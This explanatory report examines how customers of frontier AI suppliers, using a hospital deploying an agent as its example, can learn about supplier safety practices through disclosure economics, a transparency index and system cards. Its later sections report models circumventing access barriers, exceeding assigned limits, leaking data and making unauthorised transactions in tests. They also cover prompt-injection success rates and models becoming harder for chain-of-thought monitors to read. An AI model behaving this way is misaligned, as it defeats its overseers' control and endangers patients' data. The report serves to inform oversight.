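# What customers can and cannot learn about the safety practices of frontier AI suppliers: market-based and regulation-based governance

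## What a customer needs to know, and who could tell it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than about a year behind that of the best model. A few companies develop such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most users never hold a copy of the model, but send text and files to someone else's computers and get text, code or instructions back. The supplier is the company that develops the model and sells access to it. The customer is the business or public body that uses the model in its own work or products, directly or through a cloud provider or software vendor.

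A customer's safety depends partly on how the supplier trained the model, what tests it ran and how it monitors the model afterwards, none of which the customer sees. There are two broad ways to get suppliers to do this work well. Market-based governance relies on buyers, insurers, investors and private assessors, rather than the state, to reward safe suppliers and penalise unsafe ones. Under regulation-based governance, the law requires suppliers to disclose information, run tests or submit to audits, and a public authority enforces those requirements.

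At the end of 2026, not knowing a supplier's safety practices is riskier for customers than it used to be, because they increasingly use models as agents. An agent is software in which a model chooses steps and carries them out through tools such as a database query or an email account, often before anyone has read its output. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, notes that models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases.

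US federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. In June, the president ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the government was not publishing its rules for frontier models. Customers may therefore wait a long time for a federal agency to share what it knows.

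### From the supplier to the ward

A hospital group might want an agent to read patient records, send appointment changes to patients and send test results to doctors. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a hospital negotiates for a chatbot that advises its doctors and then gains access to live admissions and records. The hospital group will probably never negotiate directly with the supplier. It signs with a software vendor, which writes the agent's standing instructions, connects it to the records system and decides what it may do without asking. The vendor rents the model from a cloud reseller, which runs it on its own machines. The supplier trained the model and may not know that a hospital uses it.

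Suppose the agent texts a patient the wrong dose. The record may have been out of date, or the vendor's instructions may have been ambiguous. The reseller may have switched to a compressed copy of the model that is cheaper to run but makes more mistakes. Or the model may have learned a behaviour in training that nobody tested for. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes the general point that each party controls different components and may not see what the others' components do, let alone the whole chain. Sheh and Geappen describe a system that normally uses a specialised medical model but silently falls back to a general one when the medical model is unavailable. The doctors would have no sign that anything had changed. Sheh and Geappen recommend that the hospital forbid silent fallback and require a visible notice.

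The obvious source for this information is the vendor. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a questionnaire of 23 open questions that US state and local governments put to companies selling them AI systems. Two reviewers scored 39 completed forms for how much information they contained. On training data, 22 of the 39 got the lowest score. Twenty-one contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. In interviews, vendors who built on other companies' models described an "inability—not unwillingness" to answer.

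These vendors, many of them small, sold to local governments and feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public-records requests. A hospital group that signs a confidentiality agreement might well learn more about the vendor's own methods, but the vendor still could not disclose facts it never had.

European law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to give some information to the companies that build on them, but not much. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) concludes that the documentation the AI Act entitles makers of hiring tools to receive covers the model, its development and the origin of its data only at a high level. The Act leaves the rest to written agreements between the toolmaker and the model's developer, who usually has far more bargaining power. Brundage and colleagues argue that even an outside audit of a company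 building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

### What the hospital would ask

Suppliers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection. They then have it attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust the model towards whatever scored well. The hospital would want to know whether its records and messages will be used to train the next model, a worry that Kuehnert and colleagues also heard from public agencies. It would ask what the scoring rewarded, and whether the supplier caught the model earning high scores without doing the task. An agent that had learned to do this could tell a nurse that a message went out when it had not. The hospital would also ask what the model could access during training and who could have copied or altered it, since tampering at that stage could affect every customer at once.

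The hospital should first ask whether anyone tested the model for a use like its own, as an agent with access to private records and with hostile text planted in them. A model that answers medical exam questions well may still obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a referral letter. The hospital should also ask which version the supplier tested. It may be using a different one under the same name, because the company that hosts a model can store its numbers less precisely or cut parts out to save computing. Finally, it should ask who did the testing and what they could see. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Suppliers that granted more access could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

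Monitoring covers customers' use of the model. The hospital wants the supplier to notice if someone hijacks the agent, and to know whether the supplier must then warn the hospital. But the hospital is also wary of monitoring, because a supplier that watches for misuse reads traffic about patients, or has software read it.

Monitoring also covers the supplier's own agents. Suppliers run models internally, including unreleased ones, and an agent with access to the supplier's code and storage could leak customers' data or interfere with the next model. The hospital would ask what those agents are allowed to access and who reviews their actions. It cannot learn this by testing the public product, a point Brundage and colleagues make about internal systems generally.

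### Publishing, verifying, enforcing

Disclosure means that the supplier publishes an answer to one of these questions, for example that it tested this version against planted instructions and the model resisted nearly all of them. Verification means that somebody else confirms the claim, perhaps by inspecting the test logs and the record of which version ran. Enforcement means that somebody can force a repair, impose a penalty or stop the sale if the claim turns out to be false or the result too weak.

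Any of these can exist without the others. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that documents can appear to provide visibility while containing nothing a reader could verify. If the hospital tests its agent with 200 planted instructions and the agent ignores them all, the hospital has learned something about the product but nothing about whether the supplier told the truth about training. The hospital could in principle enforce a contract term that requires the supplier to report security breaches within days, but the term is of little use if the hospital never finds out that a breach took place.

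In the most common case, customers can read a supplier's safety commitments but cannot enforce them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a rule that barred it from training more capable models without proven safety measures. Customers could read the new policy and decide whether to stay, but they could not hold the company to the old one. TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback* advised technology managers to treat such commitments as "a signal of intent, not a guarantee".

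Market-based and regulation-based governance differ in who verifies and enforces, and most real arrangements mix them. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue for insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence alongside regulation, and do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. California's law, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies power to verify. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors do the inspections while public bodies set minimum standards and punish negligent audits. Even the hospital's private contract depends on a court to enforce it, and if the hospital is public, the buyer is part of the state.

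How hard buyers can push for safety depends partly on who pays for accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier that sells to several competing firms. Accidents cost the firms money but don't harm the supplier, so the supplier gains from safety only through the access fee it negotiates with each firm. Because bargaining splits the benefit, the supplier recovers only part of what its safety spending is worth to everyone else and may spend too little. Competition generally drives the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit.

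This result is theoretical and concerns everyday errors, such as unqualified advice, not catastrophes. But the firms in Tsoy's model, unlike the hospital, know how much the supplier has invested before they negotiate the fee. If they didn't, the supplier's incentive to invest would presumably be even weaker.

### Where an answer might come from

The hospital can begin with the supplier's own documents. A system card, published with a model, describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is the supplier's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Incident reports, by the supplier or by outsiders, describe failures of a model or of the supplier's controls. The hospital can also run its own tests, read the contract and press for changes to it, and look up whatever the law makes suppliers disclose. Outside assessors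 provide evidence ranging from published evaluations to attestations, which are signed statements that certain controls exist or worked over a period.

In the table below, "can check" means that the hospital can answer the question with evidence it has itself. "Can read a claim" means that it must rely on someone's statement, and "cannot learn" means that the source is unlikely to help. The entries are first guesses, which still need to be tested against what suppliers publish, sign and permit.

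| The hospital's question | Supplier's documents | Incident reports | Own tests | Contract | Outside assessors | Legal disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training:** do our records go into the next model? | can read a claim | cannot learn | cannot learn | can read a claim | can read a claim | can read a claim |
| What did the scoring reward, and did the model game it? | can read a claim | can read a claim | cannot learn | cannot learn | can read a claim | cannot learn |
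| Who could copy or alter the model, and what could it reach? | can read a claim | can read a claim | cannot learn | can read a claim | can read a claim | can read a claim |
| **Testing:** how does the model behave with tools and private records? | can read a claim | can read a claim | can check | cannot learn | can read a claim | can read a claim |
| Is our version the one that the supplier tested? | can read a claim | cannot learn | cannot learn | can read a claim | can read a claim | cannot learn |
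| Who ran the tests, and with what access? | can read a claim | cannot learn | cannot learn | cannot learn | can check | can read a claim |
| **Monitoring:** must the supplier warn us of misuse or a breach? | can read a claim | cannot learn | cannot learn | can check | cannot learn | can check |
| What may the supplier's own agents touch, and who reviews them? | can read a claim | can read a claim | cannot learn | cannot learn | can read a claim | can read a claim |

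Some of these entries are less certain than they look. A hospital that repeats the same tests every week might notice that its model has changed, but not what the supplier or reseller changed. The column for outside assessors is more debatable. An assessor who has read the training logs may have checked a claim thoroughly, but the hospital receives only a statement and cannot repeat the check itself. How much more reliable that statement is than the supplier's own word depends on what the assessor saw and who paid for the work.

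## When suppliers disclose without being made to

Economists sort a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying (the colour of a coat), from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only through use (the taste of tinned tuna). In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge at reasonable cost even after using the product. In one of their examples, a patient whose appendix has been removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased, and so has to take the surgeon's word that the operation was necessary.

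The hospital's questions fall into all three groups. Whether the contract obliges the supplier to report a breach is a search quality, because the hospital can read the contract before signing. Whether the supplier keeps that promise is a credence quality. How the agent behaves with tools and private records is an experience quality, though the hospital can observe some of that behavior in a trial on invented patients before putting real ones at risk. Most of the other questions concern credence qualities. After years of use, the hospital still won't know whether its records went into the next model, what the scoring rewarded in training, who could have altered the model, whether it is using the version the supplier tested, or what the supplier's own agents can access. If the supplier names the people who ran its tests, the hospital can look them up, but it can't tell whether the supplier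 left out a test that went badly.

An outsider whom buyers trust can turn a credence quality into a search quality. Diners can't inspect a restaurant's kitchen, and if they fall ill, they can't be sure which meal caused it. But if an inspector grades the kitchen and the owner posts the grade in the window, diners can read it before they go in. This is why much of the evidence on disclosure comes from restaurants.

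### Two opposite predictions

George Akerlof argued in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example, that high-quality goods tend to disappear from a market when buyers cannot see quality. Suppose five suppliers sell models whose safety is worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to a buyer, and each supplier needs a price of at least 80% of that value to cover its costs. Buyers know the spread but not which supplier is which, so they offer everyone the average, 50. The two best suppliers need 80 and 60, so they leave. The average of the remaining three is 25, but the best of them needs 40, so it leaves too. The average is now 12.5, and the supplier worth 25 needs 20, so only the worst supplier stays. Buyers would have been willing to cover every supplier's costs if they could have told the suppliers apart.

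AI suppliers are unlikely to leave the market like this, because customers also pay for what a model can do, which they can see for themselves. A supplier is more likely to stay and cut back on work that no customer sees, such as reviewing what its internal agents did overnight. Jin and Leslie similarly argue in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that restaurant owners have little reason to invest in hygiene that diners can't recognise. They add that reputation can reduce the problem, and that diners still eat out partly because health inspectors maintain a minimum standard.

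In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately reached a much more hopeful result, which economists call unravelling. They showed that suppliers can have reason to disclose their quality even when no law requires it. Suppose each of the five suppliers can publish its true quality or stay silent, publishing is free, and buyers can check the figure. If everyone is silent, buyers pay 50. The best supplier can get 100 by publishing, so it does. The remaining four have an average quality of 37.5, so buyers will pay a silent supplier only that much, and the supplier of quality 75 publishes too. The price paid to a silent supplier then falls to 25, so the supplier of quality 50 publishes, and then to 12.5, so the supplier of quality 25 publishes. Only the worst supplier stays silent, and buyers can infer that its quality is 0.

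If publishing costs 20, the three best suppliers still publish, because each keeps more than it would get by staying silent. The supplier of quality 25 would keep only 5 by publishing, but buyers pay 12.5 to a silent supplier, so it stays silent along with the worst. If publishing costs 40, only the best supplier publishes. The supplier of quality 75 would keep 35 by publishing, but it gets 37.5 by staying silent.

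If buyers can't check the figures, every supplier claims 100, so buyers ignore the claims and pay 50, as they did in Akerlof's market before any sellers left.

| Supplier's quality | Publishing is free | Publishing costs 20 | Publishing costs 40 | Buyers cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | publishes, keeps 100 | publishes, keeps 80 | publishes, keeps 60 | claims 100, gets 50 |
| 75 | publishes, keeps 75 | publishes, keeps 55 | silent, gets 37.5 | claims 100, gets 50 |
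| 50 | publishes, keeps 50 | publishes, keeps 30 | silent, gets 37.5 | claims 100, gets 50 |
| 25 | publishes, keeps 25 | silent, gets 12.5 | silent, gets 37.5 | claims 100, gets 50 |
| 0 | silent, gets 0 | silent, gets 12.5 | silent, gets 37.5 | claims 100, gets 50 |

These results assume that everyone starts out silent. When publishing has a cost, the outcome also depends on what buyers expect. Suppose publishing costs 40 and buyers already expect the supplier of quality 75 to publish. They would assume that a silent supplier has a quality of 0, 25 or 50, and pay 25. The supplier of quality 75 would then do better to publish and keep 35. So buyers who routinely expect suppliers to publish may get more of them to do so, even if publishing is no cheaper.

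Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the supplier has the information. Every supplier in the example knows its own quality, but a real supplier may never have tested its model against hostile instructions planted in patient records, and so may have no result to hide. Buyers therefore can't treat every silent supplier as the worst, and a supplier that expects a bad result has a reason not to run the test.

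### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or send nothing. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. Disclosure was free and had to be truthful, so in theory every sender with a number above 1 should have shown it.

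Senders showed high numbers but held back low ones. How much they held back depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender showed no number, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses, so hiding a low number was often sensible.

A hospital's professional buyers may be warier than people in a laboratory game, but feedback is a problem for them too. Nobody ever tells them the true level of a credence quality, so a buyer who has been too trusting about a supplier's training for five years may never have had a chance to find out.

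### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results. County inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but diners had not seen the scores. From January 1998 every inspected restaurant received a card with an A for 90 points or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 received a card showing only the number. Cities within the county could decide whether to make display compulsory, and some took months to do so. Until then, their restaurants received the same cards but could choose whether to display them.

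Jin and Leslie used these delays to compare compulsory with voluntary display. They followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and allowed for changes in how inspectors awarded points. Scores rose by 4.4 points (5.3%) where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points (3.9%) where it was voluntary. Jin and Leslie warn against reading the small gap as support for unravelling, because restaurants in the slower cities may have expected compulsory display to arrive soon and cleaned up in advance.

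Jin and Leslie also checked whether diners responded to hygiene ratings. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by 1% at C restaurants. Where display was voluntary, A restaurants gained only 3.3%, and the study could not reliably distinguish the effect on B and C restaurants from the effect on A restaurants. Jin and Leslie suggest that diners may not have known the rules, because news coverage stressed that display was compulsory without explaining that in many cities it was not. Diners who didn't know that a restaurant could have displayed a card had no reason to be suspicious when it didn't.

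Researchers now dispute the study's best-known result, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected many more years of data and found that admissions were already falling from the peak of a very large salmonella outbreak in southern California when the cards arrived. The original method also produced nearly the same "effect" in southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintain that admissions fell compared with central and northern California. They accept that the fall is not statistically significant compared with the rest of southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rules may have improved restaurants nearby.

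Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue. But the dispute weakens the finding on scores, because Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to show that higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens and not just more generous inspectors. The finding that diners responded to a standard grade once they could see it remains secure, but it is less certain how much kitchens improved.

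A later scheme in Maricopa County, Arizona, is a cleaner test of voluntary disclosure. From 2011, restaurants there could choose whether to have their grade posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of the inspections that followed led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often, as the theory predicts. But among restaurants graded A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think that some restaurants post to prove themselves, while some of the best show their confidence by not posting. *False Modesty* offers a related explanation, that customers may take boasting about good news as a bad sign.

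Diners in Maricopa County who avoided every restaurant without a grade would have missed some of the cleanest kitchens. Yet the conditions for unravelling were all in place, since a public inspector had already visited each restaurant, scored it on a common scale and paid for most of the work. By contrast, an AI supplier that volunteers a safety result usually chooses the test, runs it and writes it up itself.

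### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers mainly from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have measured how much AI suppliers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. "Foundation model" is the researchers' term for a large general-purpose model that others build on. Each indicator records whether the company discloses a particular fact about its flagship model or its own practices. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

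Several indicators closely match the hospital's questions. One is whether the company explains how users learn that it trains on their data. Another is whether it discloses the quantization (a form of compression) of the model that customers get. Others cover protection against model theft, the outside parties that tested the model, and security incident reporting.

The researchers asked 23 companies to fill in a report and eventually scored 13, seven of which had filled one in. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent and checked its findings by hand. They then discussed the scores with the companies.

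Companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the two companies shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks.

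A high score means that a company has disclosed a lot, which may include bad news. For example, a company gets credit for publishing its risk thresholds even if they are lax. The index is therefore a fair measure of whether suppliers are disclosing as the unravelling argument predicts, but a poor guide to which supplier is safest.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four low-scoring companies, xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26). Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so a good part of the fall comes from the choice of companies. But some of it reflects a real loss of information. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon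 emissions, but in 2025 it published none of these.

The companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The list of companies had changed here too. Of the nine companies scored in both years, all wrote their own reports in 2024, and all but Mistral and Anthropic did in 2025. That decline is smaller than the headline figures suggest, but it is still the opposite of what unravelling predicts.

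The 2024 edition is the most encouraging evidence for buyers. When the researchers first asked companies to answer a fixed list of questions and publish the replies, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it was easy to give, such as a statement that a company did not use human labour to create training data. The companies could have published the new information at any time, but they did so only after the researchers publicly asked for it and scored them.

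Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the index. They are the five companies in it that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. If unravelling were under way, IBM's score of 95 should have put pressure on all the other companies to disclose more. Wan and colleagues suggest that the five want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. The researchers do not expect market forces to bring improvement on many of the most opaque topics.

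The index doesn't show which assumption of the theory fails. Cost is probably one reason suppliers withhold details of their training data, since a list of sources could help anyone who wants to sue over them. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. For test results, the bigger problem may be that they are hard to check. Most of the companies publish evaluations, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and none adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without being any better, and a reader of the results can't tell. A supplier gains less from good results when they are hard to confirm.

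### Do business customers get more?

Four of the 13 companies sell mainly to businesses: IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon. On upstream matters they scored about five times as many points on average as the other nine, which sell to consumers or to both. This seems to favour market-based governance, since it is what one would expect if business customers ask harder questions and suppliers lose sales when they can't answer. A bank or a hospital has lawyers who worry about where training data came from, and a large contract can justify the work of replying. The gap is also widest on upstream matters, which are mostly credence qualities that customers could never have discovered by using the product.

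Four companies are too few to establish this, and they differ from the other nine in other ways. All four wrote their own reports for the index, compared with only three of the other nine, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that do so score considerably higher. IBM and AI21 Labs also let anyone download their models, so they have less to keep secret. Amazon, the only one of the four in the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle group overall, and its disclosures closely resembled Google's.

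The earlier results don't fit the explanation very well either. In 2023 AI21 Labs and Amazon were among the three lowest scorers of the ten companies in the index. AI21 Labs has since risen from 25 points to 66. Unless the company changed its customers in those two years, something else must explain the rise, perhaps a decision by its managers to take the index seriously. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models the hospital's vendor is more likely to use, are among the nine companies with low upstream scores, although all three have plenty of business customers.

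A better test would be to track individual suppliers and check whether they disclose more as the share of their income from businesses grows. The index could eventually make this possible, but it has only three editions so far, and the latest uses a new set of indicators. The December 2025 edition appears to be the most recent, and suppliers have since replaced many of the models it covers.

For the hospital, the total scores matter less than the individual indicators. It can pick out the ten or so that match its own questions and see which suppliers satisfied them. If a supplier missed one, the hospital should neither overlook the gap, as many players in the laboratory did, nor assume the worst, which would have been a mistake in Maricopa County. It can ask, preferably through the vendor and before signing, whether the supplier ran the test and, if so, whether it would show the result in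 confidence. A confidential answer is less risky for the supplier than a public one, because competitors and litigants are less likely to see it. If the supplier says it never ran the test, the hospital knows what it has to test itself. If the supplier ran the test but won't show the result even in confidence, the hospital has much more reason to be suspicious than a gap in a public index gave it.

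## Reading a system card as evidence

The hospital should read a supplier's published results before asking for unpublished ones. Most of the published results are in the system card that accompanies each new model. These documents used to be much shorter. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that developers release every machine-learning model with a one- or two-page document. It would explain what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people, since a system that analyses faces well on average may do badly with dark-skinned women. The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 also covered the filters and usage rules around the model.

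The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* describes Anthropic's system card for that model as 150 pages long and contrasts it with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7, and thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* gives the length of the new card as 244 pages. Few hospital buyers will read that much every six weeks, so they need a way to find the claims that matter to them and judge how far to trust each one.

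Most current cards have five main parts. Capability tests measure what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as helping to make a weapon. The misuse section reports how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals). The alignment assessment covers whether the model does what its developer and users intend when it could do otherwise, for example whether it lies about unfinished work. The fourth part records threshold decisions, in which the supplier compares the results with its own safety framework and chooses safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, records the decision that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The last part summarises tests by outsiders.

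### Questions to ask about each claim

A customer first needs to know exactly which version the supplier tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms, with more safeguards on Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also redirects most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. A hospital that asks Opus 5.5 to look for weaknesses in its network may therefore get its answer from Opus 4.8. Models can also change after release. OpenAI warns that the Astra card's figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

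The hospital also needs to know whether the safeguards were on during testing. Suppliers often test a model without the filters that surround it in the product, to see how it behaves on its own, so the results may look worse than the product is. A buyer is more likely to miss the opposite problem, a good result that depends on a safeguard the buyer doesn't have. For example, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm less well than earlier models. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, or standing instructions, of claude.ai, its own chat service. The hospital's vendor writes different instructions, so a distressed patient who texts the hospital's agent may not benefit from that change.

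The number of trials matters most when a supplier reports no failures. If a model passes all 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 20,000 trials without a failure, that upper limit falls to about 0.015%.

An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of the instructions planted in outside content (which suppliers call "prompt injections"). At that rate, an attacker with 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks of its own, and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time. Anyone who can send referral letters to the hospital can make far more than 15 attempts.

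Most claims compare a model with the supplier's previous one, and the rate of unwanted behavior can remain unacceptable even after a large improvement. When Astra met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, it looked for a way around it in 19% of test runs, down from 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes and that it had switched off controls that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. Even so, the hospital would not be reassured if its agent tried to get around locked patient records about one time in five.

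When a supplier reports that a model stayed below a threshold, the buyer should check who set the threshold, because it was usually the supplier. In the card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic explained that its policy required no new risk tests because the model was not "notably more capable" than the last one. The policy defined that phrase partly as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Anthropic ran some automated tests anyway.

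The hospital can also ask who ran and graded the tests, and what the supplier left out. An earlier OpenAI model graded several of Astra's tests. Using a model makes it practical to grade tens of thousands of runs, but a grader from the same family may share the weaknesses of the model it is grading. To find omissions, the hospital can compare the card with the previous one and ask about any tests that are missing. OpenAI disclosed that it had dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

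Finally, the hospital has to decide whether the result applies to its own agent, which has different tools, instructions and permissions. OpenAI's workplace tests show how much these can matter. OpenAI placed each model in applications such as email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes easy. It ran the tests with and without a "confirmation policy", an instruction on when the model should stop and ask the user.

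| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, so a vendor that leaves it out can't rely on the figures measured with it. But the policy made almost no difference to how often Astra leaked data, which is the hospital's main worry. The 4.5% figure is a good reason for the vendor to run a similar test on its own agent, but it doesn't predict how often the hospital's agent would leak a record, because the tests were deliberately hard.

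### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, says that the model is still far from replacing Anthropic's own researchers and that, by internal measures, AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. This is one of the card's better-supported claims, because the threshold is clear and METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested a closely related question. METR had 10 business days of access and set the model five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic reports that outside testing was consistent with its conclusion.

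METR was open about the limits of this work. The work was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold, and it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), could easily mislead readers about METR's role on alignment, because it mentions the outside evaluators immediately before claiming that Opus 5.5 performed better than any earlier model on Anthropic's own alignment audit.

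Another claim is more relevant to the hospital's concerns but less detailed. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Without the underlying rates, the hospital cannot tell whether attempts fell from, for example, 20% to 3% or from 0.2% to 0.03%, a difference that would matter to it. Anthropic described every attempt as low severity and "self-reported", which presumably means that the model disclosed it. The hospital would need to check the full results for the counts and for how Anthropic searched for attempts that the model did not disclose.

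*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that, in an audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios, Opus 5.5 beat recent Claude models on nearly every measure. A customer should also find out which measures were the exceptions.

On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold, which concerns making known weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. The CB-1 judgement is believable partly because it is inconvenient for Anthropic, which keeps expanded biological safeguards on the model. These safeguards can obstruct legitimate work, so a hospital with an infectious-disease laboratory might have to apply to Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists.

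The CB-2 decision depends more on judgement. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. A reader has to read the Mythos 5.1 card to assess that reasoning.

Anthropic has also changed the wording of the threshold. According to thezvi, a model used to cross it if it could significantly help people trying to make a new weapon, but now the model must be able to replace scarce, world-leading experts, which is harder. Anthropic called this a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card. thezvi objects that the new wording treats expertise as the only obstacle that counts, when many smaller obstacles also protect the public. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic again cites the model's limited ability to substitute for scarce expertise. A reader who prefers the old wording can't tell from this whether Opus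 5.5 would have crossed the old threshold.

Anthropic's description of alignment risk has changed too. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described Fable 5 as posing "very low" alignment risk. The September card rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The two judgements do not cover exactly the same thing, but a customer who noticed the change could look for the explanation in Anthropic's August risk report.

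### GPT-6 Astra

Astra usually writes out its reasoning (its "chain of thought") before it acts. OpenAI has other models check this text and the record of Astra's actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the card, states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

Several tests support this. In one, OpenAI asked models ordinary questions and told them to write their reasoning in an odd way, such as alternating capital and small letters. The idea is that a model unable to control its reasoning this way may also be unable to disguise it. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. The result held across three sets of questions and eight kinds of instruction. In other tests, monitors that could read only the chain of thought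 did worse with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative.

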